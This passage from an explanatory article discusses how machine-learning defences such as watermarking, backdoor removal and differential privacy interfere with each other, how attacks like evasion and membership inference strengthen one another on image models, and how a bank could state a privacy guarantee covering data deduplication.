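Watermarking can conflict with backdoor removal because a watermark and a poisoner's backdoor both make the model respond to a hidden trigger. A program that removes backdoors has no obvious way to tell which trigger belongs to the owner.

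The timing of a defence can determine whether it conflicts with another defence or helps it. Removing backdoors after training conflicted with adversarial training, but removing suspicious records beforehand improved both measures. When a later defence was also present, removing outliers before adding the watermark generally worked better than removing them afterwards, which would make sense if the filter treats watermarked records as outliers. Combining two defences with the same aim can also help, as when the researchers added a second protection against evasion after adversarial training.

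The favourable result for private training and outlier removal is relevant to deduplication, because an outlier filter also decides what to do with one record by looking at others. But it gives little evidence about the privacy guarantee. The researchers trained with an ε of 50, which allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. They measured privacy with a membership inference attack, whereas the 2023 attackers planted records to exploit the filter itself. Sharma and colleagues also assume that combining threats creates no new kind of attack beyond those the combined defences address. Landseer can therefore find defences that interfere with each other, but it isn't designed to find a privacy side channel.

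All the experiments used CIFAR-10 and one small neural network. Thirteen of the 15 results agree with at least one earlier study, but the researchers warn that conflicts may depend on the particular techniques used.

### Attacks that strengthen each other

Attackers can also combine methods, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*. They studied four attacks on trained models: evasion, membership inference, property inference and attribute inference. Property inference estimates a feature of the whole training set, such as its share of women. Attribute inference uses a model's internal calculations to guess a hidden trait of one person or image.

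They tested four pairs on three image datasets and three model designs. These are the results for one design, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10:

| Supporting attack | Main attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Attribute inference | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Evasion | Membership inference | 66.4% | 85.1% |
| Evasion | Property inference | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Property inference | Membership inference | 63.1% | 66.9% |

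The first gain is partly due to a poor starting point. Attribute inference was only 50% accurate, no better than guessing, because the attack was trained on data with the wrong balance of traits. Property inference supplied the right balance. With the two other model designs on the same dataset, attribute inference was already about 91% accurate, and property inference added only about two percentage points.

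Evasion helps membership inference because the size of the change needed to fool the model tends to differ between images it trained on and images it didn't. The attacker can measure that change and use it as extra evidence of membership. On a dataset of photographed places, this raised the share of training images identified from 0.1% to 49%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, for an attacker with full access to the model and some of its training data.

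An attacker may need hundreds of substitute models to achieve these gains. In the experiments, property inference used 1,000 of them for each possible answer. Even so, a bank that assigned evasion to one tester and privacy to another could underestimate the leak, because the second tester's attack would be stronger with the first tester's measurements. The gains are also a reason to doubt Landseer's assumption about combined threats.

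### Stating the guarantee for the whole pipeline

To restore the guarantee, the bank has to define *S* as the letters it collects, before any clean-up, and the outcome as everything an outsider can observe. It then needs a limit on how much one collected letter can change the result of all the steps together.

The most direct method is to add more noise. If one letter can change at most eight training records, the bank can train with an ε of 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625 and still promise 0.5 overall. If it uses Laplace noise, it has to add eight times as much, which makes the result less accurate. The bank also has to enforce the limit of eight, because ordinary deduplication doesn't set one. Allowing for the 256 changes in the 2023 experiment would take 256 times as much noise.

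The bank could instead make deduplication private by adding randomness to its decisions, then add that step's ε to the ε of training. Hu and colleagues warn that private versions of such steps are more complicated, so engineers are more likely to make mistakes in them. Some also need more data than private training. The bank could also design the preparation step using only public data, so that no customer's record affects how the bank treats another's. This requires good public data, and a program that compared letters only with public text wouldn't notice two copies of the same private letter.

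Hu and colleagues also adapt an existing method that checks the data before training. The program estimates, with some added noise, how many records would have to change before the data became badly behaved. If the estimate is too low, it doesn't train a model. The check adds one more ε to the total. They work out the method for a step that simplifies data with many features, and say it would work for other steps too. If the bank used it to protect customers' privacy during deduplication, a gang could stop the monthly training by sending in the right pattern of letters, which could leave the bank with an outdated model.

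None of these methods works for a filter that blocks exact copies of training text. The filter is meant to react to a single record, so adding one letter to the training data can change an answer from certain to impossible, which no finite ε allows. The bank would have to either remove the filter and rely on private training to limit memorisation, or tell customers that the guarantee doesn't cover the answers the filter changes.
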